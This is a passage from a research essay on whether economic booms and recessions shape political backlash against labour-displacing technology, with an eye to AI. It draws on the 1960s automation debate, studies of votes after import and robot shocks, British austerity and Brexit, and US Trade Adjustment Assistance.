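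Opponents worked through unions, hearings and open letters. In 1960 dockworkers on the West Coast let employers bring in machines in return for guarantees against layoffs and a fund for early retirement, an example of the compensation bargain. In March 1964 a group of academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memo warning that technology would soon cause mass unemployment.

The federal government first responded with retraining. A federal plan quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014) would train hundreds of thousands of workers over four years, particularly in places with chronic unemployment, in skills to replace those that automation had made obsolete. The Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962 put this kind of retraining into law. As the job market improved, the programme shifted towards young and disadvantaged people, whom employers were still not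 hiring.

In August 1964 Congress created a commission to study the problem. Its members included Walter Reuther of the car workers' union, the economist Robert Solow and, later, Thomas Watson Jr of IBM, who dissociated himself from anything it recommended about computers. The report, the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress' *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), explained unemployment with simple arithmetic. The unemployment rate falls only if

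g > p + n − h,

where g is the growth of output, p the growth of output per hour, n the growth of the labour force and h the rate at which average working hours shrink. If machines let people produce 2.8% more per hour each year, the labour force grows by 1.9% and hours shrink by about 0.4%, output has to grow by more than 4.3% a year just to reduce unemployment. In the late 1950s output had grown by only 2.4% a year. The commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points a year would have kept unemployment from rising.

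The commission therefore attributed the general level of unemployment to weak demand, but concluded that technology determined which people lost their jobs. It rejected any attempt to slow technology down. According to a summary of its recommendations, it wanted the government to act as employer of last resort and to guarantee families a minimum income.

Unemployment was 5.1% when Congress passed the law that set up the commission and 4.0% when the commission finished. The rate was also 4.0% in November 2026, but in the 1960s the labour force was growing quickly and employers hired enough people to absorb the growth. In 2026 the labour force was shrinking, so n was negative.

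### Did full employment end the worry?

The fall in unemployment is strong evidence that automation had not made mass unemployment inevitable, but weaker evidence about why people stopped worrying. The commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote in the introduction that both conditions and public concerns had changed since 1964. He credited the tax cuts that began in early 1964 with reducing unemployment. But the commission was not a neutral judge, since it had just concluded that demand was the remedy for unemployment, and Bowen cited no polls.

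Fast growth alone did not calm people. The New York Review of Books noted that the economy was already booming when Congress set up the commission, with unemployment at 5% and gradually falling. In Commentary's *Automation and the State*, the economist Ben Seligman complained that output had grown by as much as 6% a year without creating jobs for the displaced, young and unskilled people who most needed them. If the economy affected how people reacted, it did so through hiring. The United States in 2026 is in a similar position, with fast growth and weak hiring.

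Three other changes could explain why the subject faded. The Vietnam War and inflation gave people new worries, and Bowen mentioned both. The predicted wave of layoffs did not come, and the commission found no sharp break in the pace of technical progress. Retraining and union contracts also softened some of the losses. All of this happened in about two years, as unemployment fell, so it's not possible to tell from this episode which change mattered most.

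Even with unemployment at 4%, members of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress disagreed, as one would expect from their jobs. Reuther and two other union leaders signed the report but objected that it lacked urgency. Two business members thought it gave too little weight to the benefits of technology.

### Economic conditions and political power

The argument that economic conditions explain resistance to machines rests on when and where it occurred. The wool-finishing machines were decades old when the Luddites attacked them during a trade depression. Threshing machines had been spreading faster since about 1810, but the great revolt against them came after a bad harvest, and they led to the most unrest in parishes far from other jobs. In the 1960s, concern about machines faded as employers hired more workers. On this reading, people will tolerate a machine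 when the workers it displaces can soon find other work.

The 1930s had by far the worst job market of the three cases but almost no machine-breaking. People seem to have needed a machine to blame as well as a shortage of jobs. In 1830 farm labourers could see threshing machines taking their winter work, whereas in 1933 the obvious culprits were banks. Similarly, when American unemployment reached 9% in 1975, public argument was mostly about oil and inflation. A recession that begins with a financial crash could therefore reduce tolerance for AI less than a milder one in which employers say that AI is replacing their staff.

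Frey (2019), in *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt*, an essay based on his book *The Technology Trap*, notes that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1770 and 1840 while average wages, after inflation, barely changed. Workers had good reason to object, and they petitioned Parliament and then rioted. Frey argues that they lost because they had no political rights and the state had sided against them.

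Some rulers outside Britain resisted new machines. Several European cities banned automatic looms in the seventeenth century because they feared unrest. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past*, also by Frey, describes a steam-powered cotton mill in Shanghai in 1876 that local officials refused to support because the craft guilds fiercely opposed it. In Britain the guilds had lost their influence. Parliament made destroying machinery punishable by death in 1769, more than forty years before the Luddites, so the slump of 1811 cannot explain why the British state sided with machine owners.

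Economic conditions help explain when people resisted machines, and political power helps explain whether they succeeded. During the Luddite years, people in the textile districts had very little tolerance for the machines, but the government's tolerance never wavered.

Frey expects a different outcome now because workers can vote against machines instead of breaking them. The later two cases only partly support this. American workers could vote in the 1930s and the 1960s, and they won public jobs, union rights, unemployment insurance and retraining, but no lasting limit on machines. Frey notes that in 2017, 85% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they favoured restricting machines to dangerous work, but Congress passed no such law. Votes seem to have had more effect on what governments gave workers who lost out than on which machines employers could buy.

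A third explanation is that too few people lost out. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* estimates that active Luddites never numbered more than the low thousands, at a time when textiles employed up to a million people, and argues that many more people gained from cheap cloth. This count may understate sympathy for the Luddites, since people could be hanged for helping them. Inflation-adjusted wages already account for cheaper cloth, so if they were flat, the average worker was not gaining much. The same article observes that AI threatens lawyers, accountants and writers, who are far more numerous and influential than the croppers of Yorkshire. By its own reasoning, opposition to AI would then have a better chance of succeeding.

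These three cases cannot establish how economic conditions affect resistance to machines. All three are famous because people protested or worried, so they leave out slumps in which machines arrived quietly and booms in which workers resisted them. They come from only two countries, and they are so far apart in time that wages, voting rights, unions and the welfare state all differed. The machines were also adopted in every case. To learn what makes a government stop a technology, historians would have to study places such as Shanghai in 1876 and find out how prices, wages and employment were changing there.

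## Votes and tariffs after import competition and robots

The surge of Chinese imports after 2001 and the spread of industrial robots since the early 1990s made rich countries richer overall but cost some workers their jobs. Both hit some places far harder than others, so researchers can compare votes in otherwise similar places, much as Caprettini and Voth compared parishes on different soils. The results are fairly convincing evidence that such disruption changes how people vote, but much weaker evidence on whether a strong national economy would have softened the reaction.

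### How the comparisons work

Most of these studies start from the mix of industries that a region had before the shock. Researchers multiply each industry's share of local jobs by what later happened to that industry nationally, and add up the results:

exposure = Σ (industry's share of local jobs × national shock to that industry).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two towns each have 20% of their workers in factories. All of the first town's factory workers make furniture, while in the second town 2% of workers make furniture and 18% make aircraft parts. If Chinese imports take an extra 30% of the national furniture market and an extra 1% of the market for aircraft parts, the first town's exposure is 0.20 × 30, or 6 points, and the second town's is 0.02 × 30 + 0.18 × 1, or about 0.8. The towns have the same share of factory workers, and neither town's industries developed in anticipation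 of Chinese competition, so if their votes later diverge, imports are a plausible cause.

Imports from China can also rise for reasons unrelated to China. In a housing boom, Americans buy more furniture of every kind, which raises imports but also keeps local furniture factories busy, so the imports would look less harmful than they were. If imports of Chinese furniture are also rising in similar countries, such as Germany, Japan and Australia, the cause probably lies in China's factories. Researchers therefore use only the part of the rise in American imports that the other countries' imports predict. Economists call such a predictor an instrument. Studies of robots do the same with the robots that other countries' factories installed.

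The method fails if all the rich countries had the same boom at the same time, or if furniture towns were already changing politically for some other reason. Researchers control for education, race, past votes and many other factors, but can only control for what they can measure. The method also estimates differences between places, not national totals, which matters a lot for questions about booms and recessions.

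### Chinese imports and American polarisation

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) studied how this affected American politics, using Chinese imports to eight other rich countries as their instrument. They found that between 2002 and 2010 the chance of electing a Republican to the House of Representatives rose by 11.8 percentage points more in a congressional district at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports than in one at the 25th.

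That estimate is barely statistically significant, and the effect on the Republican vote share was slightly negative and could easily be zero. Republicans seem to have gained a few points in closely fought districts, where that was enough to win seats, while Democrats added votes in districts that were already safe for one party or the other. In presidential elections, where every county chooses between the same candidates, the same gap in exposure raised the Republican vote share by about 0.9 points between 2000 and 2008, and by about 1 point between 2000 and 2016.

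Import competition strengthened both the left and the right. Donations from left-leaning donors grew about 35% more in the more exposed district, and donations from right-leaning donors about 23% more, while those from moderates showed no clear difference. Exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, and exposed counties without one became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats became less likely to win in both. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way raises the risk of chance findings. If the pattern is real, though, we could predict that politics will get angrier in a town hurt by AI, but not which policies its voters will want.

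Members of Congress reacted more narrowly. Autor and colleagues cite research by Feigenbaum and Hall, who found that import competition made members more likely to vote for protectionist trade bills. The effect was equally large in safe Democratic and safe Republican seats, and about twice as large in competitive ones. Members from exposed districts changed their votes on trade, which voters blamed for their losses, but did not systematically change how they voted on other subjects.

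The recession may have turned older losses into votes. Exposed districts were no more likely to elect Republicans in 2004, 2006 or 2008, and the effect appeared in 2010, when US unemployment was above 9%. But 2010 was also the first midterm election under a Democratic president, and the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, supplied many new candidates. Opinion also seems to have moved before seats did. By 2008, Fox News, a conservative channel, had already gained about four-fifths of the extra market share it would have in exposed areas by 2016. The Republicans' advantage lasted until at least 2016, when unemployment was back below 5%, so six years of recovery did not remove it.

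### Chinese imports and nationalist voting in Europe

European voters reacted similarly. In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, Colantone and Stanig (2018) found that larger import shocks raised support for nationalist and radical-right parties in 15 west European countries between 1988 and 2007. They measured each region's exposure from its historical industries and used Chinese imports to the United States as the instrument. British regions more exposed to Chinese imports also voted more strongly for Brexit, although welfare cuts may also have contributed.

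The study's data end in 2007, before the financial crisis, so the reaction against imports did not depend on an exceptional slump. Some of the countries did have ordinary recessions in those years.

The reaction also extended beyond people who made things that China now made more cheaply. Colantone and Stanig report in *Globalisation and economic nationalism* that people in the same region voted alike whether or not they worked in the affected industries. A teacher in a town that has lost its textile mill keeps her salary, but she sees shops close, house prices fall and her former pupils leave. If AI does the same to a town or a profession, more people will change their vote than lose their jobs.

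### Robots and the radical right

Robots are a closer comparison with AI than imports are, because a firm that buys robots stays in business and often grows. Colantone, quoted by Bocconi University, where he worked, argues that import competition caused whole industrial districts to decline, whereas firms that adopt robots are successful, and their profits could in principle pay for redistribution. But those profits may go to shareholders who live elsewhere.

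The losses from robots can also be hard to see. According to research on Germany by Dauth and colleagues, robots cut manufacturing jobs and services made up the difference, but there were fewer factory jobs for new workers. A young man who would once have joined a car plant might now drive a delivery van. A study based only on his current job would classify him as unaffected by robots.

In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied 13 west European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each person's chances of working in various occupations, based on how people had found work in the pre-robot labour market. To measure the person's exposure to robots, they combined these chances with how easily machines could do each occupation and how fast the person's country was installing robots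 that year. More exposed people were more likely to vote for the radical right, even after controls for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and exposure to globalisation.

Sources give two figures for the size of this effect. Bocconi University reports a gap of 3.5 percentage points in support for the radical right between a person more exposed than three-quarters of the sample and a person more exposed than only a quarter, when average support was about 5%. The World's *The Italian job* (2022) gives an increase of 2.8 points on a base of 4.8%, which it describes as the difference between how people actually voted and how they would have voted without automation.

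The World's description is implausible for voters as a whole, because if robots had added 2.8 points to the average, they would account for more than half of the radical right's 4.8%. The 2.8 points more likely describe the effect of a fixed increase in one person's exposure, perhaps of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average). The two figures would then roughly agree. In a bell-shaped distribution, the gap that Bocconi describes is about 1.35 standard deviations, and dividing its 3.5 points by 1.35 gives about 2.6. On that reading, the 2.8 points compare more exposed voters with less exposed ones and do not measure how many votes the radical right gained because of robots.

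The World reports that exposed voters' shift to the radical left was only a third as strong as their shift to the radical right, even though the left offers more help to people who lose their jobs. An earlier study by the same researchers, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig's *We Were The Robots* (2019), covered 14 countries and found that mainstream left parties, if anything, lost votes. It suggests several reasons. Governments short of money since the financial crisis could not make believable promises of compensation. Unions, which used to connect factory workers to left parties, had weakened, and *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (2025) found that union membership fell in the west European regions more exposed to robots. The radical right also made a broad promise to take back control from distant forces, without having to say which of them had caused job losses.

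### Did robots elect Donald Trump?

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, applied the regional method to the 2016 US presidential election. They estimated the rise in exposure to robots in 722 local labour markets from each market's mix of industries and the growth in robots in each industry between 2011 and 2015. They then compared the Republican share of the vote in 2012 and 2016. In their preferred estimate, each additional robot per thousand workers raised Trump's share by 1.3 points. They calculated that if exposure had hardly risen, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have voted for Hillary Clinton and made her president.

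The link between robots and votes is more secure than the claim about the election result. The preferred estimate uses each area's 1980 industry mix as its instrument, but it still relies on American robots, so it could also reflect other changes in the same American industries. Frey and colleagues also tried an instrument based on robots in ten European countries, which answers that objection. With all their controls, however, it predicted American exposure too poorly to be useful. The estimate was 6.8 points with a standard error of 5.9, which is compatible with a wide range of effects, including none.

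Comparing counties within the same state without an instrument gives an estimate of about 0.5 points. Frey and colleagues think simple comparisons like this understate the effect. But if we scale their calculation down to the smaller estimate, only Michigan switches to Clinton and Trump still wins.

Autor and colleagues did a similar calculation for imports and found that halving the Chinese trade shock would have tipped the same three states, though they describe this as a notional exercise. The two claims could both be true, because fewer than 78,000 votes decided the three states together, and anything that moved one voter in a hundred was enough to change the result. The election does not show that robots or imports had an enormous effect. Voters were not choosing a policy on robots either, since Trump barely mentioned technology in the campaign and promised instead to bring back jobs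 in mines and factories.

### Winners, and blame that lands elsewhere

These studies look for people who lost out, which can make technology seem more politically dangerous than it is. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (2022), Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll also looked for winners, combining surveys that followed British workers between 1997 and 2017 with data on how much computer technology each industry used. Digitalisation benefited a majority of workers, especially skilled ones. Skilled workers in industries that digitalised faster became more likely to vote, to support the Conservatives and to support whichever party was in government.

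This helps to explain why decades of office computing caused no voter revolt, and it suggests that voters' response depends on how many people a technology helps. If AI makes most office workers more productive and they keep some of the gain, they may reward the government that allowed it. If AI replaces skilled workers instead, the group that rewarded governments for digitalisation would have a grievance.

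People who do lose out to automation may also blame something else. Using a national survey of Americans taken around the 2016 election, Wu (2021) found in *Misattributed blame?* that workers in jobs at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want limits on immigration, even after she controlled for the usual explanations of those views.

Wu gives two main reasons. Politicians can easily campaign against foreigners and promise a tariff or a wall, whereas with automation there is no one obvious to blame and no simple remedy. People also like technology. In a 2011 survey she cites, only 6.9% of Americans agreed that more emphasis on developing technology would be a bad thing.

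Wu compares people at one moment, with no outside shock, so something else about workers in routine jobs could explain their views. But experiments support her interpretation. Anelli and colleagues cite one by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, in which people deciding on layoffs dismissed more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring. They also cite Di Tella and Rodrik, who found that people want trade protection after a shock to jobs even when the cause is technology or weak demand.

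On the other hand, people do name technology when asked about it. Frey and colleagues report a 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work but able to work. About 35% gave technology replacing jobs as a reason, slightly more than the 32% who mentioned jobs going overseas. A voter may know that software replaced her and still vote on immigration, because that is the issue on which the parties offer her a choice.

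This pattern may not hold for AI. In 2016 no well-known politician was campaigning against robots, and few Americans could have named a company that made them. By late 2026 AI companies are famous, AI is unpopular, and towns are holding votes on data centres. People who once blamed foreigners could now blame the technology itself, which experiments comparing AI with offshoring can test. If people still blame foreigners, as Wu found they did, AI could cause a good deal of political anger without leading to any rules on AI, and the resulting restrictions would fall on immigrants and trading partners instead of AI companies.

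There is very little direct evidence on AI and votes. A conference paper, *Tech Waves and Political Tides* (2024), estimated exposure to robots, computers and AI using surveys from 26 European countries and regional votes in France and Poland between 2002 and 2022. Its preliminary findings link all three technologies to the growth of the radical right, and it suggests that AI could extend the radical right's support beyond middle-skilled factory workers to highly skilled professionals.

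However, ChatGPT was released only at the end of 2022, and nearly all of these votes took place before most people had used a modern AI system. The measure therefore probably reflects which jobs AI might one day affect more than which jobs it had already affected. No known study has yet linked how people vote to their exposure to today's AI systems.

### Why these studies cannot settle the question about booms

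The studies measure the gap between exposed people and others. In words, the typical regression for several countries is:

a person's vote = b × exposure + the average for that country and year + personal characteristics + chance.

The second term keeps researchers from mistaking the effect of a scandal or a popular new leader, which can change votes across a whole country, for an effect of robots. But it also absorbs the growth rate, the unemployment rate and everything else that is the same for everyone in a country that year. *Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support*, for example, compares people's occupations with their parents', using surveys from 11 countries between 2002 and 2020, and controls separately for every country in every survey round. It can therefore show that people who fell below their parents' status voted differently from others in their country, but not how a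 recession affected both groups. The American studies compare places within one country over the same years, so every place had the same national economy and its effect ends up in the overall average.

Three invented countries show how much this hides. The figures are the percentage of people who vote for a protest party.

| Country | Exposed, boom | Others, boom | Exposed, recession | Others, recession | Average gap |
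|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the economy makes no difference | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| B: a recession angers everyone equally | 8 | 4 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| C: a recession angers only exposed people | 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

A standard study would report an effect of 4 points in all three countries. Growth doesn't keep protest votes down in country A. It keeps them down among everyone in country B, and only among exposed people in country C. To judge whether the next recession would threaten its AI policy, a government would need to know which of these cases applied to it.

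Researchers could distinguish country C from the other two by adding a term that multiplies exposure by the national unemployment rate. They could still estimate this term with the control for each country and year, which removes only what exposed and unexposed people have in common. A positive coefficient would mean that exposed people react more strongly when unemployment is high. No known study of votes after import or robot shocks includes such a term. Frey and colleagues control for local unemployment at the start of their period, but this accounts only for unemployment's own effect on votes and doesn't test whether robots mattered more where unemployment was already high.

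The test would be hard to do well. A survey may cover 100,000 voters, but everyone in Austria in 2008 faced the same national unemployment rate, so the effective sample is the number of countries and elections, perhaps a few dozen in all. And because firms shed routine jobs mainly in downturns, a larger reaction in a recession might only mean that more people had just lost their jobs to machines.

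The closest comparison to this test is still the one from 1830, in which threshing machines led to less unrest near manufacturing towns. More recent research covers only the effect of downturns. Autor and colleagues cite work showing that far-right movements did better in the 1930s in European countries with longer slumps, and that anti-establishment parties gained more in the European regions that the Great Recession hit harder. These findings make country A look unlikely, at least for severe slumps. They cannot distinguish B from C, and support for parties is a poor guide to whether people will tolerate a technology.

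### Do governments raise trade barriers in bad times?

Trade policy is a useful test of how governments, as opposed to voters, respond to a downturn. Tariffs and similar barriers are the standard way to shield people from this kind of disruption, and records of them go back decades.

Chad Bown and Meredith Crowley, in *Import Protection, Business Cycles, and Exchange Rates* (2013), examined temporary trade barriers in the United States, the European Union, Australia, Canada and South Korea from 1988 to 2010. These barriers include the extra duties that governments charge on imports they judge to be unfairly cheap. Before the financial crisis, governments imposed more of them when unemployment at home rose and when their trading partners' economies weakened. From that record, Bown and Crowley predicted a surge of new barriers in the Great Recession. The actual increase was much smaller, partly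 because exchange rates moved in a way that limited new barriers and partly because governments became less likely to impose them on trading partners whose economies were shrinking.

Andrew Rose was more sceptical in *The March of an Economic Idea?* (2013). Using a much broader set of countries and measures of protection, he argued that trade barriers may have risen in recessions before the Second World War but had not done so systematically since. Both results can be right, because temporary duties are a small part of trade policy and the part most likely to follow the economy. A firm that wants one usually has to show that imports are injuring it, which is easier when its sales are falling. General tariffs are not tied to injury in this way, and international agreements limit how far most governments can raise them.

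The largest American tariff increases of recent decades fit Rose's view. Donald Trump's administrations imposed them in 2018 and 2025, when the economy was fairly good and unemployment was about 4%. Most of the surge in Chinese imports was over by 2010, so the tariffs came years after the damage, once voters in the affected places had helped elect a president who promised them.

This evidence suggests two things about AI policy, although both are extrapolations. A recession alone might produce few new restrictions, because the one kind of protection that reliably rose with unemployment has no counterpart in AI. A steelmaker can file a complaint about imports and ask for a temporary limit, but a company or union harmed by AI has no office that takes such complaints. Restrictions could also arrive during a boom, long after the job losses, if AI does lasting damage in particular places or professions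 and a candidate finds a way to win votes with them.

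## Austerity and safety nets

Many of the British places that lost most to Chinese imports also had the deepest benefit cuts after 2010, so their votes for Brexit may reflect import competition, the cuts, or both. Spending cuts could worsen a backlash even if compensation doesn't prevent one, because families that lose a benefit know which government took it, while those whose benefits continue may not give anyone credit.

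### Benefit cuts and the rise of UKIP

A coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats took office in Britain in 2010 and set out to reduce the large deficit left by the financial crisis. Over the next five years, spending per person by local districts fell by 23.4% on average, after inflation. The cuts ranged from 6.2% to 46.3% and were steepest in the poorest areas. The government also cut benefits for people of working age, mostly from April 2013, while spending on pensions kept rising.

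The economist Thiemo Fetzer used the unevenness of these cuts as a natural experiment. Fetzer (2018), in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, took existing estimates of how much the benefit reforms would cost each district. The average loss was £447 a year per working-age adult, but it ran from £177 in the City of London to £914 in Blackpool, a poor seaside town. He then looked at votes for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), whose main aim was to leave the European Union. In words, his basic equation is:

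UKIP's vote share = the district's average + its region's trend + γ × (loss per adult, counted only after 2010) + chance.

If γ is positive, UKIP gained more where the cuts were larger. Fetzer found that in a district with the average loss, the cuts added 3.58 percentage points to UKIP's share in the 2014 European election and 11.62 points in the 2015 local elections. His later summary, *Austerity caused Brexit* (2019), puts the range at 3.5 to 11.9 points. Before 2011, UKIP's vote had not been growing faster in the districts that later lost the most, which makes it less likely that the party would have risen there anyway.

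The lower figure, from European elections, is safer because UKIP did not stand in every local contest. Fetzer counted its share as zero where it had no candidates, so part of the jump in local elections comes from the party deciding to run. Both figures also involve some extrapolation, because they compare the average district with one that lost nothing, and even the City of London lost £177 per adult. If the effect is proportional to the loss, the European election figure implies a UKIP gain of about 7.3 points in Blackpool and 1.4 in the City. The data support the difference between these two estimates better than they support either estimate alone.

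Fetzer also followed individuals, using a survey that returned to about 40,000 households. He concentrated on three reforms with clear rules about who lost money or faced new tests:

- The government stopped funding a benefit that paid poor households' council tax, a local tax on homes.
- The "bedroom tax" cut housing benefit for social tenants by 14% if they had one spare bedroom and by 25% if they had two or more.
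- A new disability benefit replaced the old one and required stricter assessments.

Together these reforms affected about 10% of the people in the survey. After the reforms took effect, those people became 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points more likely to support UKIP, when average support in the survey was only 4.7%. The result held when Fetzer compared the same people before and after the reforms and accounted for changes that affected everyone in their district. Many people affected by the first two reforms fell behind with their council tax or rent. Disabled people moved to the new benefit showed no such financial strain, but they also became more likely to support UKIP and to say that public officials did not care about people like them.

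Older economic losses seem to have mattered more once the cuts began. Districts with many routine jobs or many people without qualifications were no more inclined to UKIP than other districts for most of the 2000s, and swung towards it only after 2010. Fetzer shows that less-educated workers' pay had been falling behind for years, and that rising benefits had made up some of the difference until the cuts stopped the increase. Studies of imports and robots have not tested whether people exposed to them react more strongly under some economic conditions than others. Fetzer's findings are close to that pattern, but the condition was budget policy, and the reaction grew during a recovery, as British unemployment fell from about 8% in 2011 to about 5% in 2016.

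### The step from UKIP to Brexit

Fetzer mostly measured votes for UKIP, so the claim that austerity caused Brexit also requires a link between UKIP and Leave votes. Across districts, each extra point for UKIP in 2014 went with about one extra point for Leave in the 2016 referendum, so he treated a UKIP gain of 3.58 points as a similar gain for Leave. For local elections the ratio was about 0.82, so a UKIP gain of 11.62 points corresponds to a Leave gain of roughly 9.5. In his survey, which tests the link more directly, people hit by the three reforms were about 7 points more likely to favour Leave than similar people in the same district.

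| Evidence | Effect on those studied | Implied effect on Leave's national share |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 European election | UKIP +3.58 points in the average district | About 3.6 points |
| 2015 local elections | UKIP +11.62 points in the average district | About 9.5 points |
| People hit by three reforms | Leave +7 points among about 10% of people | About 0.7 points, from direct effects only |

Leave won by 51.9% to 48.1%, so a shift of 1.9 points to Remain would have produced a tie. Either election estimate is large enough to change the result, but the direct effect on individuals is too small. For the total effect to reach 1.9 points, the cuts would also have had to raise support for Leave by about 1.3 points among the other 90% of people. This is plausible because changes to tax credits and child benefit reached far more households than the three reforms did, and Fetzer estimates that local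 output fell by about £2.50 for every pound of benefits lost, so shopkeepers in poor towns probably suffered too.

The weak point is the conversion of UKIP votes into Leave votes. A lifelong Eurosceptic who left the Conservatives for UKIP because of the cuts would have voted Leave anyway, so his switch raised the UKIP vote without raising the Leave vote. The ratio between UKIP and Leave votes across districts can't show how many such voters there were.

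McKay and Bailey (2018), two doctoral researchers in political science, criticized the paper on different grounds in *Brexit wasn't caused by austerity, and here's the proof*. They argued that after 2010 UKIP shifted from pursuing educated, middle-class Conservatives to campaigning on the doorsteps of poorer and less secure white voters, and received much more media attention. On this view, UKIP gained support by reaching voters who were already receptive. They also noted that the cuts directly hit few people, and doubted that everyone else knew which benefits the government had cut in their area.

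The political scientist Robert Ford objected that UKIP did best in 2014 among voters who thought the cuts had not gone far enough. In a reply to his critics, Fetzer used the same survey to show that about half of UKIP's voters thought the cuts had gone too far or much too far. Only about 6% wanted them to go much further, compared with 1.6% of other voters. Ford's chart was accurate, but it described the party's typical supporter, and the people who tip a close vote are those who changed their minds most recently. The same party may attract both people who want a smaller state and tenants who have just lost £14 a week.

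Fetzer partly accepted the point about UKIP's strategy. He found no sign that the party had started fielding more local candidates in the places austerity hit hardest, but said the data were imperfect and the question deserved more work. He attributed 6 to 11 points of Leave's 52% of the vote to austerity, and about 35 points to people who would have voted Leave whatever happened.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in a blog post also called *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, found the argument fairly convincing but suggested two rival explanations. The hardest-hit places may have been moving towards UKIP anyway, or national hard times may have moved voters there without any local effect of the cuts. Fetzer's surveys make the first less likely, because people changed their views at about the time their own benefits changed. The second is harder to dismiss, because benefit claimants are poorer than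 their neighbours and a national squeeze on living standards could have angered them more even without benefit cuts.

On balance the evidence that cuts raised support for UKIP is good, and the evidence that they decided the referendum is much weaker.

### Cuts that cost the government nothing

Research on other European countries also links cuts to protest voting. Gabriel, Klein and Pessoa compared European regions and found that austerity increased support for extreme parties and reduced turnout. Baccini and Sattler (2020) found that it helped the radical right, but not the radical left, in economically vulnerable regions. European governments sometimes cut spending in good years as well as bad ones, which let Baccini and Sattler check that recessions did not explain their result. Foster and Frieden's *Compensation, Austerity, and Populism* covers 189 elections in 17 west European countries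 between 1990 and 2017. Among types of spending, income support for the unemployed seems to matter most. Cuts to it were associated with higher populist voting, especially among people who had been out of work.

Other economists have long found that governments can make cuts and stay in office. Alesina, Carloni and Lecce (2011), in *The Electoral Consequences of Large Fiscal Adjustments*, found no evidence that voters in 19 rich countries systematically voted out governments that quickly reduced their deficits. But deficits also shrink when the economy booms, so a government can look austere in this kind of test without having cut anything.

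*Austerity and Elections* (Alesina, Ciminelli and colleagues, 2024) used official documents to identify more than 250 austerity plans in 16 countries between 1978 and 2014, and matched each plan to the government that announced it. Plans that consisted mostly of tax rises and were worth 1% of GDP reduced the vote share of the leader's party by about 7%. Plans that consisted mostly of spending cuts made no difference on average, but parties that had campaigned for free markets gained votes after cutting spending, while others lost them. Austerity also lost governments more votes when they announced it in bad times, and this effect was strongest for tax rises.

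These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers counted different votes. Alesina and colleagues measured support for the party in charge, while the others measured support for fringe parties. Britain's 2015 election produced both outcomes. The Conservatives, who had led the cuts, won an outright majority, while UKIP surged. According to Fetzer, the Conservatives' coalition partners, the Liberal Democrats, lost far more support, much of it to UKIP in the hardest-hit areas, and many of their seats went to the Conservatives. The prime minister, David Cameron, then had to hold an EU referendum that he had expected to avoid by governing in another coalition.

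A government that cuts help for displaced workers might therefore see no warning in its own election results. VoxEU's *Austerity and elections*, a summary by the same economists, suggests that governments can save votes by timing cuts for a boom. That may help a party get re-elected, but it may not prevent the backlash. If Baccini and Sattler are right, cuts in good years still benefit the radical right in vulnerable places, and displaced workers will have less support when the next recession comes.

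### Aid for Americans who lost their jobs to imports

To win acceptance of trade, the United States gave training and income support to workers who had lost their jobs because of imports. President John F. Kennedy proposed the programme, called Trade Adjustment Assistance, in 1962. A group of three workers or their union could file a petition, and a federal investigator decided whether the workers qualified.

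*Costly Jobs* (Margalit 2011) used records of individual plants to study how layoffs affected the president's vote. Voters punished the president more for local jobs lost to foreign competition, especially when firms moved work abroad, than for jobs lost in other ways. Between 2000 and 2004, the punishment was milder where the government had certified more of the affected workers for aid. The effects were small. Margalit estimated that trade-related job losses reduced the president's national vote in 2004 by about 0.2 points, a figure quoted by the political science blog Good Authority.

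Aid may also reduce demands for tariffs. Kim and Pelc's *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection* found fewer requests for protection from imports in counties whose workers had a history of winning aid, after allowing for how hard imports had hit each county. The pattern also appeared within the steel industry, which often asks for extra duties on cheap imports. But counties that win aid may differ in other ways, such as having stronger unions or friendlier local politicians, which could explain some of the lower number of requests.

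Balcazar and Lee (2025), in *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration*, got round this problem by studying delay. The law gave investigators 40 days to decide on a petition, but in 2009 they took 153 days on average. Some were habitually slower than others, and the office assigned petitions mainly by workload and experience, without regard to where the workers lived, so whether a town got a fast or a slow investigator was close to luck. Balcazar and Lee found that counties with slower investigators swung further towards Donald Trump in 2016, compared with 2008 and 2012. The effect was larger where unions were strong, probably because members told each other about the wait. In surveys, union members in places with slow investigators trusted the government less and were less supportive of American involvement abroad, but non-members showed no such change.

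This is the best evidence that the quality of compensation affects political attitudes, but it only compares prompt aid with late aid. It doesn't show how towns would have voted without a programme, and people might be angrier about a broken promise than about never having been promised aid.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours free trade, argues that if Trade Adjustment Assistance was meant to win support for trade, it failed. The tariffs of 2018 and 2025 make that hard to dispute at the national level, but a programme can calm the places it serves well and still be too small or too slow to change national politics. Kim and Pelc (2021), in *How Responsive is Trade Adjustment Assistance?*, found that the aid had tracked job losses less closely since the 1990s, and that areas where it responded poorly voted more heavily for Trump. The programme stopped taking new cases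 in July 2022, after Congress failed to renew it. US unemployment was about 3.5% and few people were demanding help, which may have made it easier to let the programme lapse.

### Welfare spending and the populist right

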